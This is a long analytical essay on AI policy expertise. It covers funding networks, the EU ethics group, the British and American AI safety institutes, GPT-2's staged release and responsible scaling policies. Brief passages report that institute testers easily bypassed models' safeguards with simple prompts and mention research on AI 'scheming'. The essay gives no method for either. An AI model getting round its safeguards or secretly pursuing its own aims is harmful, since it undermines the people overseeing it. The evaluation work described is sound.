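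The reimbursements weaken the charge, because taxpayers paid for Buchanan's time in government. His programme at CSET also had a second donor, the Hewlett Foundation, whose *Georgetown University* page records a $2 million grant in 2019. The controls had support well outside the network, from national security hawks in both parties who wanted to slow China's military regardless of their views on uncontrollable AI.

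Horizon's fellows also worked on the controls. One supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped. In 2019 Open Philanthropy had hoped to make officials less preoccupied with technological superiority, but its grantees had the most effect on a policy that officials could support for the sake of that superiority. ELSI researchers had a similar opening with genetic discrimination laws, because the scientists who funded their work also wanted those laws.

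RAND's influence on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is more disputed. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies, among other things, to tell the government when they trained models with more than a set amount of compute. A few days before it was issued, Matheny told a RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week. In a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's (2024) website, Cruz told Matheny that RAND seemed to have had an "outsized role" in drafting the order. RAND said it had given initial recommendations for some provisions, and told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the text. These statements can all be true, since staff can recommend a clause that officials then write. RAND's contribution is well documented, but it is unclear how large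 it was.

### Did future risks crowd out present harms?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on extinction would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies and distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress had little patience for technology. "There's a sense that we get one shot", he said. There is some evidence that the warnings affected senators. After Alstott and others testified about AI and biological weapons in September 2023, Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

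Hiday replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. CSET said that some of its researchers emphasised harms that were already happening. The executive order partly supports them, because it had sections on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy as well as on safety. The critics also had their own access to the White House, where Venkatasubramanian had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022.

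Crowding out is more plausible in Congress, where time is short. But Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law in the years before Horizon existed, so its inaction on present harms needs other explanations. Company lobbying is an obvious one. Five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation.

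The comparison slightly understates Horizon's influence, because a fellow works in the office that a lobbyist only visits. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society said the movement spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. That is close to Horizon's average annual income in the tax filings, but many of its fellows worked in agencies and think tanks rather than Congress. Metcalf's complaint was about who else might have held those positions. A critic of facial recognition could apply to be a fellow, but no donor of similar size was recruiting such critics for Congress.

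### How a community makes its own experts

Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, began studying the AI safety community in 2022 with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was giving large sums to AI safety that year, and the researchers started with the people and projects his Future Fund supported. They wanted to know how a small, close-knit group was reaching the press and government, and how it would keep reproducing its ideas. FTX went bankrupt that November, but the community kept growing.

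The study appeared in 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the journal First Monday. It is a qualitative analysis of what the community writes, funds and rewards. Ahmed and her colleagues call this group an epistemic community and look at four places where it produces knowledge and recruits members. Princeton CITP summarises the study's argument.

- **Forums and career advice.** Newcomers often start with blogs and a small set of books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and then join web forums. Advisers such as 80,000 Hours steer them towards jobs. According to the forum post *The soul of EA is in trouble*, that charity has since made AI its main focus.
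- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when very capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a disaster. Politicians can repeat a number more easily than an argument. At one Senate forum, Hendrix recalled, Schumer asked the participants for their probability of doom.
- **Research papers.** Members post much of their research online without peer review, and build on one another's work quickly because they think the matter is urgent.
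- **Prize competitions.** An organisation sets a problem and pays for promising answers. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, received 197 proposals on how to find out what an AI system really believes, and awarded $274,000.

Each activity supports the others. A forecast that dangerous AI is near makes a career in safety seem urgent. A prize gives a newcomer a problem to work on and a result to show, and a forum spreads that result to people who are hiring. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to influence the public debate.

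Ahmed said on Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics and philosophy. She said some computer science professors had used FTX money to buy themselves out of teaching and had thought of it as an ordinary grant. Others wore the movement's merchandise and said they did not agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. She also told Hendrix that she and colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to play down a project's links to effective altruism.

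The study explains recruitment well but has no comparison group. Early bioethicists also had their own journal, fellowships, bibliography and conferences, and few people take these as a sign that their conclusions were wrong. Haas's test for an epistemic community was whether its members would withdraw if evidence contradicted their causal beliefs, and an analysis of forums and prizes can't show whether they would. Ahmed had also worked at the AI Now Institute, on the other side of the divide, which may have helped her notice habits that members take for granted but made her less likely to notice the same habits in her own circle.

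### Seven ways to look qualified

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a study of the field's grants and research, finds that funding for AI governance outpaced publications. Employers who cannot judge newcomers by a long list of papers have to use other signals, which no single profession controls.

| Signal | Who awards it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Policy fellowship, such as Horizon's | A nonprofit, and a host office that accepts the fellow | Technical background, interest in public service, fit with the host |
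| Research training, such as the MATS programme | Mentors who are established safety researchers | Promise in the kind of research the mentors do |
| Forum reputation | Existing members of the AI Alignment Forum | Posts that members find valuable |
| Forecasting record | Platforms such as Metaculus, which score predictions | Accuracy on questions that already have answers |
| Company experience | The employer | Skill at building or testing advanced models |
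| Doctorate | University examiners | Original research that meets a discipline's standards |
| AI governance certificate | The International Association of Privacy Professionals | Knowledge of AI, relevant law and risk management, in a multiple-choice exam |

A fellowship is the most direct way into Congress, because the host office gets a trained person at little or no cost. It is better evidence that someone can work in such an office than that their views on AI are correct. Company experience is valuable for the knowledge of AI it gives, since few outsiders know how the newest models behave. People who have it also bring a former employer's perspective, though Zwetsloot said that some were quite critical of the companies they had left.

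The MATS programme pairs people early in their careers with established researchers. Its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. Open Philanthropy has helped fund MATS, Horizon, CSET and RAND. A newcomer can therefore go from a first research project to a government job on one donor's money, even if none of these organisations takes instructions from that donor.

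Forum reputation is the signal that depends most on insiders' approval. Membership of the AI Alignment Forum requires "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. A forecasting record is more objective, but it covers only questions whose outcomes are known. Somebody with an excellent record on elections and chip prices may be no better than anyone else at estimating the chance of human extinction, because nobody has had feedback on such estimates.

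The privacy association launched its certificate in 2024 for people who manage AI inside organisations. It resembles the exam for hospital ethics consultants, but candidates do not need hundreds of hours of experience. It tests knowledge of existing rules, which a bank's compliance department needs, but not the ability to say what the rules should be. Philosophers, political scientists, engineers and lawyers can all still claim that expertise, and donors influence which of them claims it first by choosing whom to train.

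### Speed without referees

Safety researchers who bypass journals and conferences save a lot of time. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the quickest conferences take about three months, by which time the newest models have changed. Computer science reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have had ChatGPT do their reviews that a leading conference has condemned the practice. Machine learning researchers outside safety also post papers before review. Safety researchers who post on forums can get long, careful comments soon afterwards.

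Academia was also partly responsible for the isolation. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that, until recently, most academics dismissed work on extreme AI risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Universities also could not offer the computing power the work required.

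Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Language researchers complained that newcomers studying the inner workings of models kept rediscovering published methods. Another group of scientists warned that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, risked repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on apes and language. They thought that a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected AI to be dangerous was likely to read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

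These criticisms also came from inside the community. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had done much to build the field that Transformer was criticizing. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts what mistakes their community had made. According to Longterm Wiki, their answers included insularity, too much abstract reasoning and neglect of policy.

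Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure the lack of outside scrutiny in alignment research. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, while nine discussed their own limitations in some detail. Because the sample was so small, the true share with outside checks could be as high as 28%. One person coded all the papers, and the measure is strict, since a new paper can seldom cite a replication of itself. The study also had no matching sample from ordinary machine learning, so it cannot show that safety research is checked less than other machine learning research.

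Critics have also had difficulty with peer review. Metcalf and Jenna Burrell, who edited the issue in which Ahmed's study appeared, collected papers that had struggled to find a publisher. Earlier reviewers had told some contributors that they were too negative about the computing community. The editors set up what Metcalf called a supportive process, in which the contributors reviewed one another. The editors had good reasons for this, but a safety researcher could give similar reasons in defense of the forums.

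The main danger for policy is that a proposal reaches lawmakers before any critic has read it. Alstott's licensing plan went to dozens of congressional staff while it was not public. He also sent it to the Omidyar Network, which had funded much of the rival research on present harms, and the email eventually reached a reporter. Critics read the plan about six months after the staff did.

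## Expert panels and government AI institutes, 2018 to 2026

Governments also appoint their own experts. In March 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, invited applications to join a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. According to its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, the Commission's digital policy department, DG CNECT, would choose up to 30 people for two years and appoint the chair. Members would receive travel expenses but no pay, and would be bound by professional secrecy. They could open their deliberations to the public only if a majority voted for it and DG CNECT agreed. The group had to write ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations, and the Commission added in a footnote that neither would bind it to any particular follow-up.

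### Who sat on the European group

About 500 people applied to join the European Commission's AI advisory board, and the Commission named 52 members, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. They included a researcher from Google's AI laboratory and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who had given early money to the Cambridge centre on existential risk. Another member was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 academics and 10 people from civil society. Four of the 52 were philosophers. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta also counted lobbying associations as industry, which brought the industry total to 26 seats, half the group. Ursula Pachl, who represented the consumer organisation BEUC, told them that the group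 had no academic expert on data protection.

The Commission defended the balance in a reply to the European Parliament. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, wrote that the group needed companies of different types and sizes because its work went well beyond ethics. When the group's mandate ended, industry still held 23 of 50 seats. Scientists had also held nearly half the seats on the National Commission, but Congress fixed that number by law, whereas DG CNECT set the number of industry seats itself. It had first planned a group of 30.

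### Rights first, then principles

The group, known as the AI HLEG, published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines* in December 2018. The members called fundamental rights the "bedrock" of their ethical principles. They argued that if every person has dignity, people should be free to make their own choices, which is the principle of autonomy. People can choose freely only if they have enough information, so autonomy requires informed consent. The members took the principles themselves from Floridi's comparison of earlier lists and credited Beauchamp and Childress with four of the five. They also cited a medical precedent, the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine.

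European governments had already agreed to these rights, so the members did not have to defend values of their own. The members also expected a familiar foundation to reduce uncertainty about regulation for both investors and users. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, adds in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that rights gave 52 people from very different backgrounds something to agree on. Evans had explained the appeal of the American principles in much the same way.

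Rights lose legal force when a committee turns them into voluntary principles, because a citizen can sue over a breach of privacy but not over a breach of a guideline. The final version of the EU expert group's guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, has four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group had dropped beneficence, the duty to do good. Smuha lists this among the most disputed points but does not give the arguments. One possible reason, suggested by Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine, is that companies owe their customers no such duty.

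### How the red lines disappeared

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never permit. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are machines.

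In the December draft these uses appeared under the heading "critical concerns", and the members wrote that they had not agreed how far the uses were a concern. Some of the wording was already permissive, such as where they asked for "proportionate use" of automatic identification and better ways to obtain consent. The final version does not contain the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the industry members had pressed for the change. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of Digitaleurope, a lobby whose members include Google, Facebook and Apple. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

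In Smuha's account, by contrast, no bloc could impose its views, because the rules required the group to adopt its documents by consensus. She writes that on the most controversial points, the members often did not divide by employer. Every member signed the final text, although each had the right to publish a dissent. The members also kept a general rule that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, a system "should not proceed in that form".

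Both accounts may be accurate. Under a consensus rule, any determined bloc can keep a sentence out of the text, which favours whichever side wants the document to forbid less. The members could agree that some systems should never go ahead as long as they didn't have to specify which.

Industry did not cause every deletion. The draft had a section on long-term risks, including conscious machines and AI that improves itself beyond human control. According to Klöver and Fanta, Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw if it stayed. The members argued until the last hour of their last meeting, then reduced the section to a footnote recording that some of them took such risks seriously and many thought them unrealistic. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, says he worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not adopt.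 The dispute between safety and ethics researchers that divided American experts was already under way in Brussels.

Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise of which he was "not proud", but also the best in the world on their subject, in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. By "ethics washing" he meant organising ethical debate to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He wanted to move the debate to the universities and asked the EU to set aside 12.5% of its investment for a European ethics hub and a teaching network. The American genome project's ethics programme never received more than about 5%.

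### What the Commission did with the advice

In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published the same day as the guidelines, the European Commission called the group's work "valuable input for its policy-making" and supported seven requirements that the members had drawn from the principles, such as human oversight, privacy and accountability. The Commission also hoped that a reputation for ethical AI would give European companies a competitive advantage. This is roughly what Metzinger suspected, though the Commission had never hidden it.

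The guidelines did not take the place of law. In June 2019 the same group recommended that the European Commission consider binding rules for AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives, and the Commission later said that the seven requirements were guiding its legislation. Progress was slow enough to annoy some members. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published by Tagesspiegel Background in 2020, two of the group's ethicists complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. Bonefeld-Dahl was more content, and when the mandate ended that July she praised the group's "great strides" in a statement from DIGITALEUROPE (2020).

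The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers three of the four subjects on Metzinger's list. It bans the scoring of citizens and most live facial recognition by police in public places, and it requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Military systems are exempt. The Commission had proposed several of the bans in 2021, and the European Parliament then argued for more. So the guidelines did not prevent regulation, though they may have delayed it. The expert group could only give advice, and red lines from Metzinger's list became law once elected politicians had a vote.

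### Testing as a job for the state

The British government instead hired people to examine AI models, so some of the technical questions in Dafoe's 2018 agenda became government work. In April 2023 Britain announced a taskforce on the most advanced models and gave it £100 million. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same month, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

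*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, traces the backgrounds of some of the early staff. Within 81 days the British taskforce had recruited researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI laboratories, and it later tripled that total. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, joined its advisory board. David Krueger, a safety researcher who has criticised his colleagues for avoiding peer review, was an early recruit. Jade Leung had helped to run Dafoe's group at Oxford before she worked at OpenAI. Not all the recruits came from the safety side, as Rumman Chowdhury had led Twitter's team on ethics in machine learning. Paul Christiano, the American institute's head of AI safety, had worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that ran the 2022 prize competition.

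In 2023, few people outside the AI companies and the safety community knew how to test advanced AI models, so a government that wanted results within months had little choice but to recruit from those two groups. Nobody needed to tell these recruits what to study, because hiring had already selected people with particular research interests. It is hard to see how any government could have avoided this selection effect at that speed. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, started more slowly. More than 104 days after its launch in 2024, it had no chief scientist and no head for its safety unit.

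The institute published its first results in May 2024. Staff had tested several leading models on more than 600 private, expert-written questions in chemistry and biology. Some models answered about as well as people with doctorates. They could solve hacking exercises meant for secondary school pupils but struggled with those for university students. The researchers also used prompts to try to bypass the models' safeguards, and found this easy to do with simple methods on every model.

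Tests like these measure what a model can do, usually with a score, and staff can finish them before a company's launch date. The method doesn't suit questions such as whether a benefits office wrongly refuses poor applicants. Answering that requires the office's records and rules, and access to the people it turned away. The model is only one part of the problem, and it may be a simple model that no frontier AI company made.

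Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, points out that officials used "safety" in two senses. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a safe system was one that did not discriminate or cause other harm in ordinary use. A 2024 California bill mainly aimed to prevent mass casualties and very large financial losses. The British institute worked mostly on the second kind. At the Bletchley summit, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, asked whether it was not "existential for her" when a woman's abusive partner threatened her with faked explicit images.

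A second limit was that the institutes could not demand access to models and relied on companies to grant it voluntarily. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer 2024) summarises a study of the first institutes by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, who report fears that close ties with companies would compromise the institutes' independence. They also report fears that a narrow focus on safety was sidelining other harms. Yet an institute that quarrels with the companies may have no models to test. Some AI laboratories told CFG that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work. This speaks well of its staff, but it also means that the laboratories could choose which institute tested their models.

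### New names in 2025

Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. In February Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle said its work would not change. His department also said the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse of AI, run jointly with the interior ministry.

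In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would be AI companies' main contact in government for voluntary testing. It would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

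The British institute's mandate changed, but its staff and subjects stayed much the same. Leung remained in a senior post, and the government made her vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). On its website the AI Security Institute still describes its aim as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". Its recent work includes a comparison of models' hacking abilities, which it was already studying in 2024, and a large study of how AI persuades people, which is closer to the harms that the announcement seemed to set aside. It has also extended its research partnership with Google DeepMind. Bias had not been a main subject of its published tests before 2025, so the institute gave up little of its existing work under the new mandate. Its founders and first recruits had largely settled in 2023 which questions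 it would study. The models' growing skill at hacking would probably have drawn the staff towards security even without the new mandate.

More changed in the United States. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In March NIST sent its outside research partners a new agreement, which dropped earlier references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". Late in 2024 the American and British institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for skills in biology, hacking and software. The renamed center's best-known publication of 2025 was an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Its staff again tested hacking and software skills, but also counted how often the models repeated the Chinese government's political claims. The staff kept the old methods, but the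 new mandate changed which models they examined and added a question that an administration worried about Chinese competition wanted answered. Staff departures may also explain some of the change, and the public record does not show how much each cause contributed.

By November 2026 the American body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials had asked the staff to report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, according to the same report in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The White House had also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in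 August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). NIST was still working publicly. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes a service that grades models on exclusive data, an approach that resembles that of DARPA's speech contests.

In October 2026 the British government promised its AI Security Institute another £120 million, more than the taskforce had received at the start, and £100 million for a laboratory on AI and biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented the money as part of a package that would also help British AI companies expand. The government was therefore paying both to promote the technology and to find its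 dangers, as the NIH had done with the genome. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China but is treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

### What a commission had that the institutes lack

The National Commission differed from all three AI bodies in how it got its questions and in what happened to its answers.

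| | National Commission | EU expert group | British institute | American center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the task | Congress, by law | The Commission's digital department | Ministers | The Commerce Department, with informal White House direction by late 2026 |
| Term | Fixed, 1974 to 1978 | Two-year appointments; mandate ended in July 2020 | No end date; part of a ministry | No end date; part of the Commerce Department |
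| Public access | Open meetings and hearings | Closed by default; published minutes and one open consultation | None as of right | None as of right |
| Duty to report | Yes | Yes, two documents | Publishes what it chooses | Had stopped publishing by November 2026 |
| Government's duty to answer | Within 180 days, with reasons for any refusal | None | None | None |
| Own tests | No | No | Yes, if companies agree | Yes, if companies agree |

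These differences affect whose questions the experts hear. A commission that holds hearings has to listen to people it did not choose. When the National Commission took up research on prisoners, its members and staff visited prisons and spoke to inmates. The European group came closest to this. It held an open consultation that drew more than 500 comments, and it included consumer groups and trade unions as members. The institutes have no comparable process. A company can raise a concern with them when it negotiates their access to its model, and a minister can do so at any time, but a person refused a benefit by an automated system has no regular way to ask them to test it.

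The duty to respond matters at least as much. Because the health secretary had to respond to the National Commission, the department could not ignore an unwelcome finding. If the American center finds something alarming in a new model, no rule requires anyone to publish the finding or respond to it. A fixed term also gave the commissioners some protection. They had little to lose by offending the department, because the commission was going to end anyway. Civil servants in an open-ended institute, by contrast, have to defend its budget every year.

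But the commission's design would not suit every purpose. Its eleven members could not have determined whether a model helps people make a virus, and a public hearing is a poor place to discuss that question. Formal duties also lapse when officials lose interest, as the health department's did after 1978. A commission could decide in public which harms deserve testing, and an institute could then run the tests. None of the countries with institutes in the first group tried this.

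### Proposals in late 2026

Some current proposals would supply one or two of the missing features. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte to write the American center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder for a president to move or close the center by order. Congress once had its own advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which reported to legislators of both parties until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. A similar office could ask questions that neither a president nor an AI company wants asked, as long as Congress kept funding it.

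The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, is more concerned about who chooses the testers. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims still depend "entirely" on tests by the companies or by firms they select. This overlooks the government institutes, although they too need a company's consent. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators. Its independence would depend on who paid for it and whether a company could still refuse the evaluator it was offered.

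The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI with 40 members who serve three-year terms. The panel must publish a summary of the evidence every year. The institutes have neither fixed terms nor a duty to report. Governments need not respond to the panel, and the resolution asks for findings that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. This limits the panel to what Evans would call a thin debate, about means and consequences.

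The following month, campaigners brought the same assembly the other kind of question, about which uses of AI should be off limits whatever their benefits. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes how the nonprofit helped present a Global Call for AI Red Lines there. Metzinger had raised the question in 2019, but a group of 52 people could not reach a consensus on an answer. A treaty setting such limits would need many governments to agree, and several of them are racing one another to build the technology.

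Britain's institute has begun to give some of its advice in public. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) appeared on the institute's and the government's websites the next day. No law required Burnham to publish it or to reply.

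## Governance research inside AI companies, 2019 to 2026

Government institutes need a company's consent to test its models, but the company's staff can try a model months before anyone outside knows it exists. That access attracted several of the scholars who had started the field at Oxford. Miles Brundage, who had held a research post there, joined OpenAI in 2018. Jade Leung later moved from Dafoe's group to OpenAI, and Dafoe went to DeepMind. They had formed their interests before they moved, so their work inside the companies helps to distinguish an employer's influence on researchers' ideas from its choice of whom to hire.

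### What the companies offered

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, gives a detailed account of the early years, drawing on 42 interviews with 37 people in AI research between 2019 and 2021. Many of them talked about compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model. Reproducing GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, would have cost an outside group $25,000 to $50,000. A year later, reproducing its successor, GPT-3, would have cost around $10 million. A senior member of OpenAI recalled the head of engineering at a North American university explaining that universities spread their costs over papers, and that nobody there could justify spending millions of dollars on a single one.

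Academics could still study models that companies had built, and several told Shevlane that this was now their job. But companies controlled their access. Customers and researchers used GPT-3 through an online interface, without access to its training data or to earlier versions saved during training, both of which researchers often needed to learn why the model behaved as it did.

The companies also paid better, and could easily outbid a philosophy faculty or a Washington fellowship. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, paid its research director more than $1.8 million in 2016, according to its tax filing. Few governance researchers could expect that much.

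For people who wanted to change how companies behaved, the chance to have their advice adopted may have mattered more. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that over six years his teams had started the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders look for a model's faults before its release. They also drove the first system cards, which report how a company tested a model and what it found. He advised the executives and the board directly. A professor with the same ideas would have had to publish them and hope that somebody at the company read the paper.

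### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from the internet, and it could extend a few lines of writing into several coherent paragraphs. Staff tried it during 2018, and some told a senior colleague not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, the same colleague used it to generate false news about Brexit and about a pop star caught shoplifting, and posted the results for the others, who became more worried.

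The staff already had a policy idea that suited the problem. In 2018 Brundage had led a report on the malicious use of AI, written mostly by people at Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI. They had asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication for security reasons, and had left the question open. One co-author, who worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane that "talk is cheap". At OpenAI the question could lead to a decision about a real model, and not just to another paper as it could at Oxford.

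On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2 but released only the smallest of the model's four versions. It later said it would release the larger ones in stages while it watched for misuse, and it released the last that November. OpenAI's staff feared misuse, and they also wanted the field to practise restraint before more dangerous models arrived. They were in a hurry because researchers at Google had just listed generating long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar method. OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish in the usual way and wanted to set the terms of the debate first.

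Many outside researchers disliked the decision. Some thought it futile because other groups would soon rebuild the model, and some suspected OpenAI of advertising. Shevlane explains that the company found the suspicion of advertising hard to answer because a powerful new ability both earns scientific credit and creates the danger, so a laboratory that warns about its own model will seem to be boasting.

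Shevlane judged the experiment a partial success, since a malicious person would have had to wait about four to seven months longer to download something like the largest version. Several groups that built similar models also held them back. One of these groups, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had designed its model to write false news in order to study how to detect it. The group withheld the largest versions from the public but sent them to researchers who asked. Meanwhile, a cloud computing team at Google offered free computing to people who wanted to replicate GPT-2.

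OpenAI's choice to limit risk by withholding the model also affected which dangers it discussed. GPT-2 could have helped a government sort through its citizens' messages, but existing models could do that too, so withholding GPT-2 would have made no clear difference. GPT-2 was much better than its rivals only at generating text, so OpenAI warned mainly about fake text. Shevlane calls this a "distorting effect". He argues that people who design controls on research start from what they can control, then look for risks those controls could reduce. Surveillance dropped out of the discussion because OpenAI could do little about it by itself, even though it might have been the more serious danger.

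Shevlane found the same effect outside companies. In 2020 NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, began to review the ethics of papers. The organisers accepted nearly 2,000 papers, sent 13 to ethical review and rejected four of them on ethical grounds. A conference can ask authors to write about the consequences of their work, but it cannot control how anyone uses the published method, so its reviewers concentrated on what authors wrote. One organiser told Shevlane that speculation about human extinction would not help because nobody could act on it.

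OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers, sold access to it, banned uses such as targeted political messaging, and watched for violations. This gave the company much more control than staged release had, because it could control how people used the model as well as when they got it. The service was also OpenAI's first product. Since the safest arrangement was also the most profitable, the choice does not show whether safety or profit mattered more to the company.

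Shevlane ended his thesis by describing a future in which companies keep their methods secret and sell access under government rules, while academics study the models for safety. This would suit a company like DeepMind, which he joined in April 2022. But he had finished his draft by then, and later added only what his supervisor and examiners asked for, so DeepMind seems to have hired someone who already held this view.

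### How a threshold became law

A company can also decide in advance what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Shevlane was the lead author of *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023, and his co-authors included Dafoe, Leung and Paul Christiano. The paper proposed that developers test models for abilities such as cyberattack and manipulation, and use the results to decide whether to continue training or release the model. Dafoe had asked in 2018 how anyone could measure progress and whether outsiders could check that a system was safe. The paper made substantial progress on the first question but left the second mostly to the companies' goodwill.

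That autumn the testing group at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which later became the independent nonprofit METR, promoted the idea of a "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Under the policy, the company names a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to somebody trying to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model crosses that threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards ready, such as better protection against theft and filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic modelled the policy's safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle germs.

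OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that asks developers to define levels of risk and the safeguards for each. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the AI Act.

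California went further in September 2025. Its law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess their thresholds, but it does not say where those thresholds should be. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow its own framework. California's legislators turned a kind of rule that companies already used into a legal requirement, whereas in 1974 Congress asked a commission to propose rules for researchers.

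The companies' position helps explain why thresholds spread so quickly. Only the developer can test a model before release without asking permission. With a threshold, managers know what to do with the result, but they still choose the level. Like the government institutes' tests, thresholds work less well for harms that depend on how a customer uses a model, or that build up across many products, such as lost jobs.

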